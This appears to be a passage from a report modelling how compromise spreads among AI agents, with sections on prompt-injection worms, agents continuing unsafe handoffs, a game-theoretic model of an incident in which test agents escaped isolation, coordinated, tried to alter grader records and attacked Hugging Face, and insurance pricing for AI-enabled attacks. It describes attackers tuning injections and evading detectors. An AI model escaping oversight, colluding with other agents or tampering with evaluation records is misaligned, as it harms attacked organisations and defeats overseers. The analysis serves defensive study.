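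The number of contacts, k in the *AgentWorm* formula, also did not predict the result. Across the 36 smaller simulations, the researchers compared the infected share with the average number of sharing partners, the size of the group and several other features of the network. When they pooled the four models, all the correlations were between −0.05 and +0.07. But every network was connected, so the infection could eventually spread from the planted document to everyone. The comparison therefore can't show what would happen if a company divided its staff into groups that shared nothing with each other.

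The network only partly explains the low rate of contact with infected documents, because infected assistants often left the goal out of what they wrote. They reproduced it in 69% of their documents overall, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi-K2.6 did so about half as often. An attacker who finds wording that assistants copy more reliably therefore raises contact without changing who shares documents with whom.

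### Adopting another agent's unsafe work

An agent could start an outbreak by accident, without an attacker. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying et al., 2026), from a Tencent laboratory, separates the chance that an agent begins something prohibited from the chance that another agent continues it. The paper was partly a response to reports of OpenAI's agents coordinating with one another, including in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

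The RogueHandoff-20 benchmark has 20 scenarios in areas such as finance, software release and medical communication. In each, an agent receives a normal task, a direct request to do something prohibited, or another agent's unfinished work. The unfinished work ends just before a prohibited action, and the only new instruction is to continue. A protected log records whether the agent then carries out the action.

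| Model | Harm on normal tasks | Harm after a direct request | Harm after inheriting unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

A safety test of normal tasks would have found almost nothing wrong with any of these models. A test of direct requests would have found more, but would still have underestimated the harm after a handoff, most of all for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

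In the epidemic model that accompanies the benchmark, starting and spreading are separate quantities. If p is the chance that an agent starts something prohibited at any one decision, the chance of at least one start in M independent decisions is

1 − (1 − p)^M

If each decision has a probability p of one in 10,000 of triggering compromised behaviour, the chance of at least one case reaches 63% after 10,000 decisions. Whether the behaviour then spreads depends on R0 = dq, where d is the average number of handoffs an affected agent makes before it recovers or someone stops it, and q is the chance that the recipient adopts the behaviour. If q were 40%, R0 would exceed 1 and the behaviour would spread once d exceeded 2.5. If q were 95%, d would only need to exceed about 1.05. Making p smaller delays the first case but doesn't change either threshold.

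Wu and colleagues warn against estimating R0 from their benchmark. It covers a single handoff, and they did not measure how often agents make contact, pass on unsafe work or recover. They generated the unsafe histories with a model modified to weaken its refusals, so the results may not carry over to work that goes wrong naturally. The normal-task figures are also weak evidence about rare failures, because each scenario ran once per condition and no harm in 20 trials is consistent with a true rate as high as 13.9%. The researchers do not claim to have explained the incidents at OpenAI or to have observed a chain of agents infecting one another.

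Even q varies with the model and with how much of the unsafe history it receives. GLM-5.3-Flash did harm in 5% to 20% of scenarios when it received part of the history and in 40% when it received all of it. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were zero and 85%. But in all 60 of the trials behind the zero, DeepSeek-V4-Flash either ran out of time or left the task unresolved, so the zero does not show that it recognised the danger. Counting such trials as recoveries would make the model look far more resistant than it is.

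Contact between agents can also be unplanned. Wu and colleagues examined public software for testing agents and found that two supposedly separate test environments could exchange data over a network they shared by default. A modeller working from the official design would have set the contact rate between them to zero.

### Feedback between different kinds of agent

Real groups of agents mix different models and permissions, so a single R0 can mislead even if every rate stays constant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) shows this with two classes of agent. Networked agents can write messages and shared files. Isolated agents have fewer connections but still use some of what the networked ones produce. The numbers below are invented for illustration and give the average number of agents that one compromised agent compromises before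 someone removes it.

| Source | Networked agents compromised | Isolated agents compromised |
|---|---|---|
| One networked agent | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| One isolated agent | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The infection would die out in either class alone, because a compromised agent compromises on average only 0.75 others in the networked class and 0.45 in the isolated class. But the classes also infect each other. A compromised networked agent directly compromises 0.75 networked agents and 0.40 isolated ones. Each of those isolated agents starts a chain within its own class that averages 1/(1 − 0.45) = 1.82 agents, including itself, and each agent in the chain compromises 0.55 networked agents. This indirect route adds 0.40 × 1.82 × 0.55 = 0.40 networked agents. Each compromised networked agent therefore leads to 1.15 other networked agents, so the infection grows.

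Write a and d for the rates within the two classes, both below 1, and b and c for the rates between them. The infection grows when

bc > (1 − a)(1 − d)

Here bc is 0.22 and the right-hand side is 0.1375. The growth factor per generation is the largest eigenvalue of the table, 1.092, so the number of compromised agents doubles about every eight generations. Matsuoka's second set of invented numbers, which represents stronger controls, gives a growth factor of 0.381. In the original table, lowering the rate from isolated to networked agents from 0.55 to below 0.34 would stop the growth, but a company that tested each class separately would have no reason to examine that rate.

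The calculation assumes that conditions stay about the same, that compromised agents of one class act independently, and that there are always plenty of agents left to infect. Matsuoka says that real groups of agents violate these assumptions because they share underlying models, have related credentials, are finite in number, change their connections and have defenders who adapt. Matsuoka does not list attackers who adapt, although the paper recommends testing defences against attackers who know how those defences work.

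Matsuoka breaks each number in the table into five factors that an adaptive attacker could raise: how often agents make contact, how long a compromised agent stays active, and the chances that the harmful content arrives, succeeds and persists. Raising all five by 10% increases every number by 61%. The growth factor then goes from 1.092 to 1.76 in the original case and from 0.381 to 0.61 in the controlled case, where the attacker would need to raise every factor by about 21% to start an outbreak. A threshold calculation is therefore more useful for measuring the margin for error than for forecasting.

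The R0 threshold also covers only spread from agent to agent. If a popular add-on is already compromised, everyone who installs it is affected at once, even if R0 is zero.

### Which parameters an attacker can choose

Attackers have the most control over the success rate. They choose the wording, the delivery route and the number of attempts, and they can test all of these in private first. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, an AI system repeatedly revised the instructions until they infected a second assistant through the first in more than half of test runs. This took 109 runs and $1.71 for GPT-OSS-120B, and 4,002 runs and $199 for GPT-5.6 Luna, not counting the cost of the AI system that revised the instructions.

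The search on GPT-5.6 Luna had a success rate of only about 10% after some 570 runs, and the rate then stayed near zero for roughly another 1,500 runs before it began to rise. A defender who measured the model's susceptibility during that period would have found it reassuringly low. The researchers stopped a similar search on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs, at about 20%, because of the cost. They expect a longer search would succeed, but they did not test this. A measured success rate therefore depends on both the model and how much effort has gone into attacking it.

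The attacker also chooses the goal, and an attack with a more damaging goal may spread less. When *Share-Borne AI Virus* replaced its mixture of mostly harmless goals with ones that would damage security, the share of assistants infected fell from 38% to 27% for GPT-5.6 Luna, and from 98% to 91% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *AgentWorm* describes its results as independent of the harmful task, but success ranged from 57% to 69% across its three tasks, with 750 trials of each, and that difference is too large to be chance.

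Some worms can adapt their attacks as they spread. Matsuoka describes an experiment from June 2026 in which an AI-driven worm worked out a separate method for each computer on a deliberately vulnerable network of 33. It copied itself to about 20 of them on average over seven days, and exploited three flaws that became public only after its language model had been trained. The success rate of a worm like this can change during an outbreak without any further decision by the person who released it.

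People's working habits are harder for an attacker to change. In the memory-sharing simulations, users decided who received which document and when, and the attacker had no control over this after planting the first one. A contact rate based on such habits may stay fairly stable during an attack, although the attacker can still influence how many of the documents are infected.

Detection and cleaning rates depend on both the attacker and the defender. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a classifier that checks whether an instruction came from the user flagged every infected memory from the main attack, along with 4 of 24 harmless ones. That is a good result, but the search had selected those instructions only for their ability to spread. An attacker who knew about the classifier could run the search again and keep only the versions that evaded it, so the detection rate, like the success rate, would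 not be stationary.

Other defences don't depend on recognising the attack. OpenClaw has an optional sandbox that discards any changes an agent makes to its settings file, and *AgentWorm* reports that the worm failed in every trial with the sandbox turned on. Rewording the message or trying again doesn't help the attacker, because the instructions disappear when the session ends even if they persuaded the agent. The attacker would need a flaw in the sandbox or a different way to persist. It is therefore much safer to assume a success rate of zero for sandboxed agents than 40% for agents that merely tend to refuse. None of the 82 readable public configuration files had the sandbox turned on.

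## A mean-field model of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human had told them to. On August 26, OpenAI published its account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The same day, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR also published when each of 1,206 agents arrived, joined the attack and stopped, so modellers can compare a model of a large population of attackers with what these agents did hour by hour.

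### From impossible tasks to an attack

The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent has to use a particular flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. The test's designers unintentionally included programs that can't be exploited through the intended flaw, and they estimate that these make up 30% to 40% of the targets. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

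Beginning on July 7, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. On the evening of July 8, a stuck agent found a way to post a request for help where others could read it. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of one research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

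Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper, which says that a flag counts only if the agent obtained it through the intended flaw, so they expected the grader to check this and fail them. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check, so a correct flag would have been enough. In OpenAI's words, "The agents did all of this for no improvement on evaluation score."

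The agents set up large joint projects to learn how the grader worked or to make their answers look legitimate, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects. An agent posted working Hugging Face credentials on July 10. Others gained deeper access on July 11, and hundreds of agents switched to the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack spread widely, over 90% joined it. Early on July 12, many agents stopped running at the same moment, and METR could not determine why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13, and OpenAI's monitoring raised no alarm until July 19.

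METR had AI agents label the motives of the 100 attackers that joined in the busiest hour. The agents labeled 97 as looking for information about the grader or access to it, 89 as looking for task solutions or records of earlier runs, 25 as acting on another agent's assignment and 21 as helping their peers. An attacker could have several motives, and for about 60 the main one was to understand the grader. METR did not check these labels in detail, and the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack.

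In *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety*, Graber (2026) used METR's times to calculate the share of agents on the board that were attacking at each hour. From 14:00 UTC on July 9 to 22:00 on July 10, that share stayed between 20% and 24%. At that stage, attacking mostly meant looking for a way in. A forecaster who assumed a fixed share of 22% would have been within two percentage points for those 32 hours, but by 15:30 on July 11 the share had passed 85%.

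### A game among computer owners

*Mean-field-game model for Botnet defense in Cyber-security* (Kolokoltsov and Bensoussan, 2018) treats botnet defense as a mean-field game, in which members choose their own best actions. A botnet is a network of infected computers that a criminal, the herder, controls remotely. Each computer is either protected or unprotected, and either infected or clean. Infection and recovery are random, and the infection rate depends on the herder's effort, how many other computers are infected and whether the computer is protected. Each owner decides whether to pay for protection.

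The modeller has to work out both what a single owner should do at a given level of infection and what the level of infection would be if all owners did that. An equilibrium is a state in which the resulting level of infection equals the level the owners were responding to.

Suppose protection stops every infection and costs a fifth as much per day as being infected, and an infected computer takes five days on average to clean. Owners are then indifferent between buying protection and going without when an unprotected computer spends 20% of its time infected, which happens when the infection rate is 0.05 a day. Suppose this rate is the sum of 0.01 from the herder's direct attacks and 0.5 times the infected share of all computers. The infected share must then be 8%. Since 20% of unprotected computers are infected, 40% of owners go without protection and 60% pay for it.

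Now the herder doubles the direct attacks, to 0.02 a day. A model that holds protection at 60% predicts that the infected share will rise from 8% to about 11%. But once unprotected computers are infected more than 20% of the time, more owners buy protection, until 70% of computers are protected. The infected share then falls to 6% instead of rising.

In this example, identical owners make different choices because both options cost the same. Kolokoltsov and Bensoussan focus on equilibria in which all owners in the same state make the same choice, and work out the parameter values at which the number of equilibria changes. The costs and the malware's infectiousness stay fixed, as in an ordinary epidemic model.

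### When attacking pays

In Graber's model, the population consists of the attackers, whereas in Kolokoltsov and Bensoussan's it defends itself against one herder. Every agent on the board already has the correct flag and must decide whether and when to attack. It assigns probability π to the grader checking how it got the flag.

Give a pass a value of 1 and a fail a value of 0. An agent that submits its flag and does nothing else expects a score of 1 − π. An attack changes that expectation in two ways:

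- Each hour, the agent has a small chance ψ of altering the record of how it got the flag, so that it passes even if the grader checks. This raises its expected score from 1 − π to 1, a gain of π.
- Each hour, it also sees a small chance η, the perceived hazard, that someone will catch it and shut it down. It then scores 0, a loss of 1 − π.

Attacking pays when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss:

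πψ > (1 − π)η, or equivalently π > η/(η + ψ)

An agent that is certain the grader doesn't check has nothing to gain from attacking, whatever the values of ψ and η. As π rises, the agent has more to gain and less to lose. A credible check on cheating therefore increases the incentive to attack the evidence the check relies on.

Graber's best-fitting version sets η at 0.001 per hour and starts ψ at 0.0001, then doubles ψ with each of six discoveries that agents posted on the board.

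| Discoveries so far | Time of the latest (UTC) | ψ per hour | Threshold for π |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.0001 | 0.91 |
| 1 | July 10, 09:42 | 0.0002 | 0.83 |
| 2 | July 10, 11:54 | 0.0004 | 0.71 |
| 3 | July 11, 04:42 | 0.0008 | 0.56 |
| 4 | July 11, 08:18 | 0.0016 | 0.38 |
| 5 | July 11, 11:12 | 0.0032 | 0.24 |
| 6 | July 11, 16:00 | 0.0064 | 0.135 |

Before the discoveries, an agent with π = 0.5 stays out, because an hour of attacking has an expected gain of 0.00005 and an expected loss of 0.0005. After the fourth discovery, the expected gain is 0.0008 and the expected loss is still 0.0005, so the agent attacks even though its belief and its view of the danger have not changed.

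This threshold leaves out the benefits of working together. Attackers may also find a general method of getting flags accepted, which would help everyone on the board. The full threshold is

η/(η + ψ + εaM)

where a measures how quickly attackers find such a method, M is the largest number of agents on the board at once, and ε, between 0 and 1, is how much weight an agent gives to the benefit for others. If this extra term were 0.0009 an hour before the first discovery, the threshold would fall from 0.91 to 0.50. Below the full threshold, nobody attacks. Above the simple one, everybody attacks at some point, and between the two some do.

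A general method helps agents that stayed out of the attack as much as those that joined it. With more attackers, the method is likely to be found sooner, so the other agents have more reason to wait. In a bank run, by contrast, each withdrawal gives the remaining customers more reason to withdraw. Graber argues that hundreds of agents can join an attack within hours without this kind of feedback, because they all learn of the same discovery at about the same time.

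### How well the model fits

Graber gave the model the agents' real arrival and stopping times, then searched for parameter values that would reproduce six features of the attack. The table compares the record with two versions of the model. In the original version, all agents share one belief and there are no discoveries. The other is the best of the versions in which agents have different beliefs and Graber supplied the times of the six discoveries.

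| Feature | Record | Shared belief | Varied beliefs and supplied discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that ever attacked | 57% | 54% | 58% |
| Steady share attacking, July 9–10 | 22% | None | 21% |
| Half of those on the board attacking, July 11 | 09:30 | 09:30 | 11:30 |
| Share attacking late on July 11 | 92% | 71% | 83% |
| Most agents joining in one hour | 100 | 309 | 117 |
| Attackers' median run time left on arrival, relative to other agents' | 3.9 times | 1.3 times | 2.9 times |

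The shared-belief version never produced the steady 22% at any of the 3,454 parameter settings for which Graber could solve it. Its agents differ only in when they arrive and when they stop, so a fifth of them can't keep attacking for 32 hours while the rest hold back, unless nearly everyone attacks eventually. Its typical error in the cumulative share of attackers was 5.4 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for an S-shaped curve with three parameters and no theory of behaviour.

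The model easily produces the steady minority when agents' beliefs vary. In the best-fitting version, the median belief is 0.37, and about 19% of agents have a belief above 0.91, so they attack from the beginning. The first two discoveries lower the threshold to 0.71, but only about 7% of agents have beliefs between 0.71 and 0.91, so participation barely changes on July 10. The four discoveries of July 11 raise the share of agents above the threshold from 26% to 85%, and the remaining 15% never attack.

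Because of that 15%, this version matches only five of the six features. Graber required the model to have at least 85% of agents on the board attacking late on July 11, and it gives 83%. Of the 565 agents on the board at 22:00 that day, 39 had never attacked and nine had attacked and stopped. Giving the model fewer doubters would raise the late figure, but then too many agents would attack overall.

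In a rival version, all agents have the same belief but learn of each discovery after different delays, averaging several hours. The delays spread out the rush of July 11, and this version also matches five of the six, missing only the steady minority. The case for varied beliefs therefore depends heavily on those 32 hours.

Graber's best-fitting version is no longer really a game, because its agents don't affect one another. Each compares its own belief with a threshold that the discoveries lower for everyone. Graber acknowledges this and says the game showed which thresholds mattered. But the good fit doesn't prove that the real agents ignored each other. An epidemic model in which attackers recruit other agents can also produce a steep rise, and METR found agents that joined because a peer asked them to.

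### The agents that made the discoveries

Graber supplied the discoveries only after trying to have the attackers make them, at a rate proportional to the number of attackers. In that version nobody searches until somebody attacks, so a discovery can't start an attack. When the model had a single discovery, it typically came 11 hours after the jump in participation it was supposed to cause. Graber then made a fifth of the agents attack from the start, so that their searching could gradually lower the threshold for everyone else. This could put the jump at the right hour, but 72% to 78% of agents then attacked, compared with 57% in reality. No version in which the population makes the discoveries matched both the timing of the discoveries and the size of the attack.

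Graber attributes them to individual agents rather than to the population. An agent called 38148c found the Hugging Face credentials on July 10, after the board's founder had asked for some, and made the first breakthrough of July 11. Another, called JAN183411, made the breakthrough that afternoon and went on to direct much of the attack. A third, PHASEONE[big], sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that originated with PHASEONE[big].

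Graber divides the agents into about a dozen that made discoveries and gave directions, around 100 that reproduced and packaged the results, and some 700 that used them. A mean-field model can describe the 700, because they were nearly interchangeable and read the same board. It can't represent agent 38148c, which was responsible for two of the six discoveries. About 65 agents were attacking when 38148c found the credentials, so removing it would lower the modelled rate of discovery by only 1.5%.

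The evidence that the discoverers were special is weaker than Graber suggests. If hundreds of agents search at random, some will find something, and we will know their names afterwards. JAN183411 became a coordinator only after its breakthrough. Graber also emphasizes that the eleven main coordinators had all stopped by early July 12, when the attack wound down, but hundreds of other agents stopped at the same time. The discoveries came at intervals of 100 to 2,200 hours of combined attacking time, about as uneven as a constant chance of success per hour would produce. The best evidence for Graber's view is that one agent made two of the discoveries and that it found the credentials because another agent had requested them.

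The model's agents may also be too selfish. They fail to produce the discoveries partly because they wait for others to take the risk. METR looked for agents that pushed shared work onto others while concentrating on their own tasks, and didn't notice any. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the rest. A population of such agents might generate discoveries sooner than one in which each agent considers only its own score.

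Graber proposes settling the matter by comparing agents that arrived at the same hour with the same time left. If those that received work from a coordinator attacked earlier or more often than the others, the hierarchy mattered even among the 700. METR's published data do not show which agents received which assignments.

### What the fit can show

The model takes the discoveries as inputs and explains how agents responded to them. It can't forecast an attack, because nobody on July 9 knew when the discoveries would come. The varied-belief version's typical error is 2.1 percentage points, half that of the S-shaped curve, but it also uses six extra numbers that specify when participation could jump. Graber warns against comparing scores this way.

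Graber never fitted the model to the attackers' longer run times, so that match is a real prediction, but it is not strong evidence about beliefs. Of the 502 agents that had stopped by the fifth discovery, 13% had attacked, compared with 88% of the 704 that ran for longer. Agents with more time left on arrival were more likely to still be there on July 11, so any model in which most agents join after the discoveries should predict that attackers ran for longer.

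The model's most specific claim is the spread of beliefs, which nobody has measured. METR says the agents on the board commonly expected a check, but the model requires about 15% of them to think one unlikely. Graber's log-normal distribution is also awkward because it has no upper limit, and about 16% of the best-fitting curve lies above a probability of 1. The model sets all those agents to 99.9%, and they make up most of its steady minority. Someone with the agents' written reasoning could test whether the early attackers were more certain than the others.

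The values of ψ and η are just as uncertain. Multiplying both by ten leaves every threshold in the table unchanged, so the attack is better evidence about their ratio than about either value. The model also holds the perceived hazard η constant, although agents on the board could watch others attack for days without consequences.

The model would mainly help a forecaster judge what could happen if conditions changed. It implies that many agents may have been holding back on the evening of July 10 only because attacking wasn't yet worthwhile, and that further discoveries could have brought them in, even though the steady 22% suggested that little was changing. A forecaster would have had trouble predicting how many would join, because the 32 steady hours showed how many agents were above the threshold but not how far below it the others were. Graber had to estimate that from what happened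 next.

### Closing off the record or making detection credible

The formula πψ > (1 − π)η suggests three ways to prevent an attack. OpenAI could lower π by announcing that the grader doesn't check for cheating, but a test that is known not to detect cheating has little value. Making the grader check for cheating would not help, because agents act on their beliefs and they already believed it checked.

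Graber prefers to put the record where attackers can't alter it, alone or together. Setting ψ and a to zero raises the threshold to 1, so no agent attacks if it has any doubt about the check and sees any danger in attacking. Graber admits that this is almost true by definition, because altering the record is the only benefit of attacking in the model. The result doesn't depend on how beliefs are distributed, which makes it more robust than the fit. But the protection has to be nearly complete. With η at 0.001, cutting ψ to a tenth of its starting value raises the threshold only to 0.99, and the agents at 99.9% would still attack. To deter them, ψ would have to fall to about a hundredth of its starting value.

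The agents would also have to know that they can't alter the record. METR saw no sign that any agent had erased earlier evidence from its record by July 13, but the agents kept trying, and hundreds attacked Hugging Face anyway. An agent's decision depends on the ψ it expects. Even an agent that expected ψ to be zero would have a reason to break in if it were looking for task solutions or information about the grader.

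Credible detection raises η. Graber suggests decoy credentials that no legitimate task would use and that alert the defender when somebody tries them. To deter an agent, η must be at least πψ/(1 − π). After all six discoveries, that is 0.0064 an hour for an agent whose belief π is 50%, about six times the fitted value. The threshold rises to 0.058 for a belief of 90% and 0.63 for 99%, at which point the agent would have to expect to be caught within about two hours. Agents that are nearly sure they will fail have little to lose, and METR found recruiters using this argument to persuade other agents to risk their own tasks.

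Detection also has to lead to action the agents can see. According to OpenAI, one of its teams noticed agents using an earlier message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem on July 5 didn't know how significant this was. The model holds η fixed, so it can't show how quickly a deterrent would wear off if attackers went unpunished, or how much one visible shutdown would restore it.

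All three measures apply to agents that are already on the board with a flag they don't trust. The model takes their arrival as given, so it can't estimate the effect of removing the impossible tasks or letting agents report them as impossible without failing. OpenAI lists the lack of a safe way to give up as one cause of the incident. If fewer agents had had reason to look for help, fewer might have used the board and joined the search for discoveries.

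## Insurance and loss models for AI-enabled attacks

An insurer sets a price before anyone knows what attackers will do, and usually can't change it for a year. It only needs the attack rate to stay the same until the policy comes up for renewal, but even that assumption failed for terrorism in 2001 and for ransomware around 2020.

### Pricing with a short history

The standard claims formula multiplies frequency by average size, and a new kind of risk has too few claims to estimate either. Actuaries fill the gap with credibility weighting, which mixes a group's own record with that of a larger, related group:

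estimate = Z × (own claim rate) + (1 − Z) × (related group's rate),  with Z = n/(n + k)

Here n is the amount of data on the group itself, in firm-years (one firm insured for one year). The two records get equal weight when n equals k, which is large when claims are noisy and small when groups really differ.

Suppose an insurer has covered companies that use AI agents for 500 firm-years and paid 20 claims, a rate of 4%, while similar companies without agents claim at a rate of 2%. If k is 1,500, the group's own rate gets a weight Z of 25%, and the estimate is 2.5%. Attackers then find a method that raises the true rate to 6%. After another 500 firm-years and 30 more claims, the group's own rate is 5%, Z is 40% and the estimate is 3.2%, just over half the true rate. The weighting that keeps the insurer from overreacting to bad luck also slows its response when attackers change their methods.

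When losses are too rare to appear in any record, insurers write scenarios, such as the failure of a large cloud provider, and add up what they would owe. They can also exclude the event from the policy or cap the payout. Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI agents, writes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers usually enter a new market by selling small amounts of cover and waiting for claims data. Competing insurers may underprice at first, partly to collect data faster. Waiting doesn't work for catastrophes, because the first claim could bankrupt the insurer, so insurers tend to leave the market.

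### Terrorism cover after 2001

Before September 2001, insurers commonly covered terrorism in commercial policies without charging separately for it. Afterwards, affordable cover disappeared. Trout and colleagues say this froze construction projects and grounded aircraft. In 2002, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which required insurers to offer terrorism cover and committed the government to paying most of the losses above a deductible, up to a combined limit of $100 billion a year.

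Under the terms Congress set in 2019, an insurer's deductible is 20% of its previous year's premiums in the covered lines of business. The government pays 80% of the insurer's losses above that amount if industry-wide losses exceed $200 million. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $700 million in claims would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, or $300 million in total. The government would pay $400 million and could recover money later through a surcharge on policyholders.

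The law limited how much insurers could lose by misjudging the frequency of terrorist attacks, but it did not give them an estimate of that frequency. Trout reports that insurers put effort into modelling the risk once the government had pushed them back into the market. But in the programme's first twenty years the Treasury never certified an attack as covered, so there is little evidence on whether the prices were right. Twenty years without a payout could mean that prices were too high or that a rare event had not happened yet.

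Trout concludes from terrorism, pandemics, nuclear power and cyber attacks that insurers price a risk fairly well when they know it exists but can't measure it, and badly when nobody has thought of it. For example, life insurers coped with COVID-19, but the long lockdowns surprised business interruption insurers. Trout bases the claim of good pricing partly on the insurance having stayed profitable and available. This is a weak test for catastrophe insurance, because underpriced cover is also profitable until a catastrophe happens.

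### Cyber insurance and ransomware

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files, and the criminals demand payment to restore them. Many groups also steal the data and threaten to publish it. According to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, claims equaled about 45% of premiums at the 20 largest US cyber insurers in 2019 and about 67% in 2020. Insurers also pay brokers and staff out of premiums, so they had little or no profit left in 2020.

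Insurers responded by raising prices at the next renewal. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that more than half of the brokers in one survey saw their clients' prices rise by 10% to 30% in late 2020. Insurers also reduced cover for some sectors, including health care and education. Many began to require security measures such as a second proof of identity at login and backups that an intruder can't reach.

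These responses make later loss ratios hard to interpret. A 30% price rise would reduce claims from 67% of premiums to about 52%, even if attacks remained as frequent and as damaging. A better loss ratio therefore doesn't show that the security requirements worked. The market survived, unlike terrorism cover in 2001, because most ransomware losses were small compared with insurers' capital and insurers could correct their prices within a year.

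Insurance may also affect how much criminals demand. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) say in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that ransomware groups research a victim's revenue and insurance when setting a ransom, but they give no data on this. Tom Meurs and colleagues provide better evidence in *Ransomware Economics* (2023), based on 481 attacks reported to Dutch police or handled by a Dutch security firm. Insurance was associated with ransom payments 2.8 times as large, but not with a higher likelihood of paying.

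That is a large difference, but it is in what victims paid, not what criminals first demanded. The criminals may have found the policy and asked for more, or insured companies may have bargained less hard because the insurer was paying. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare the opening demands made to otherwise similar insured and uninsured companies, and they would need evidence of whether the criminals had seen the policy.

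If criminals do look for the policy, the average claim depends on the cover the insurer sells. An insurer that doubles its limits can't assume that ransoms will stay the same. Kidnap insurers have a similar problem, and Trout cites researchers who argue that the small number of companies in that market has helped to control it.

### SaferAI's model of ransomware against small firms

Murray and colleagues built their nine models at SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit. The models cover attacks ranging from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by states. Each multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, attempts per attacker per year, the chance of success, and the harm from a successful attack. The example they publish in full covers groups of about ten criminals who enter firms with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in public-facing software, steal data and encrypt files. In the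 baseline, AI gives the criminals no significant help.

| Factor | Baseline | How the researchers reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 10 | About 200 such groups, of which 40% target firms this size; 40% of those both steal and encrypt, and 29% of those enter through a software flaw |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | A compromise between estimates of 150, 350 and 400 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | Nine steps, multiplied together |
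| Loss per success | $0.8 million | $650,000 to recover, plus a 30% chance of paying $550,000 |

The nine steps run from getting in (60%) and running malicious code (50%) to encrypting the files (80%). Each probability assumes success at the steps before it, so multiplying them is legitimate:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.064

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

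To add AI to the risk models, the researchers used two benchmarks. Cybench consists of hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench consists of real flaws that companies had paid rewards for finding. Experts saw a benchmark task and estimated what each factor would be if criminals had an AI system that could solve that task and all the easier ones. Nine human experts did this for the small-firm model. For all nine models, the researchers also simulated five experts by prompting Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as different security specialists.

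With the best AI of late 2025, the simulated experts' answers give a most likely loss of $103 million, with a 90% range from $9 million to $1.7 billion. With AI that solves every task, the most likely loss is $196 million and the range is $30 million to $2.9 billion.

The $102 million baseline is a product of most likely values, while the $103 million figure is the peak of a very lopsided distribution, so the small difference between them doesn't show that AI hardly matters. Calculated the same way as the baseline, the estimates are about $260 million for late-2025 AI and $590 million for AI that solves every task. The human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times as large. The two groups mostly agreed about probabilities, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attempts, were up to 70% lower.

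AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine models. In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large firms, the simulated experts thought AI tools might slow skilled attackers. Their estimates also had narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average of a lopsided estimate even if nothing else changes. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

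### If defenders act on the ransomware model

Running malicious code is the least likely of the nine steps to succeed, at 50%. If small firms installed software that cut this chance to 25%, and the other factors stayed fixed, annual losses would fall from $102 million to $51 million.

But when an attempt fails early, the criminals have time for another. Murray and colleagues assume that half of all attempts fail after one day's work, a quarter fail after five days and a quarter last ten days, so the average attempt takes 4.25 days. If the new software makes three quarters of attempts end after one day, while an eighth last five days and an eighth last ten, the average falls to about 2.6 days. A group working the same hours can then make about 324 attempts a year instead of 200. Losses fall only to about $83 million, so the defence saves $19 million instead of $51 million. The criminals are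 unlikely to run short of targets, because there are tens of millions of small firms and many are slow to patch.

Lower profits might drive some groups out, but few members would have a financial reason to quit. In the baseline, a group collects about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or $210,000 per member before costs. After the change it would collect about $170,000 per member, still well above the salary of a Russian security specialist, which the researchers put at around $30,000.

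The number of groups also depends on several choices the criminals make. If small firms patched their public-facing software, groups could buy stolen passwords instead, which are the starting point for about as many ransomware incidents at firms of this size. If better backups made encryption less useful, groups could steal data without encrypting anything, as the group Cl0p increasingly does. Either change would put them outside this model and lower its total, although the same people might still be robbing the same firms.

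Murray and colleagues leave out defenders' reactions because they expect attackers to adopt AI sooner than defenders, and they say the models will need constant updating. Estimates of the number of attempted attacks would be slow to update, since criminals and victims publish little about attacks that fail. The recovery cost is probably safer to hold fixed for a year, though even that fell by almost half between two annual surveys the researchers used.

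### Scenarios and estimates in "Dark Speculation"

SaferAI's approach needs a list of attacks to model. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a way to extend the list to catastrophes that have never happened. (Carson Ezell is not the Ezell who defended probabilistic risk assessment for terrorism.) They start from the usual insurance estimates. If N catastrophes happen in T years, then

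estimated rate = N/T,  standard error of the rate = √(rate/T)

Two catastrophes in ten years give an estimated rate of 0.2 a year, with a standard error of 0.14. With none in ten years, the same formulas give zero for both, as if catastrophe were impossible.

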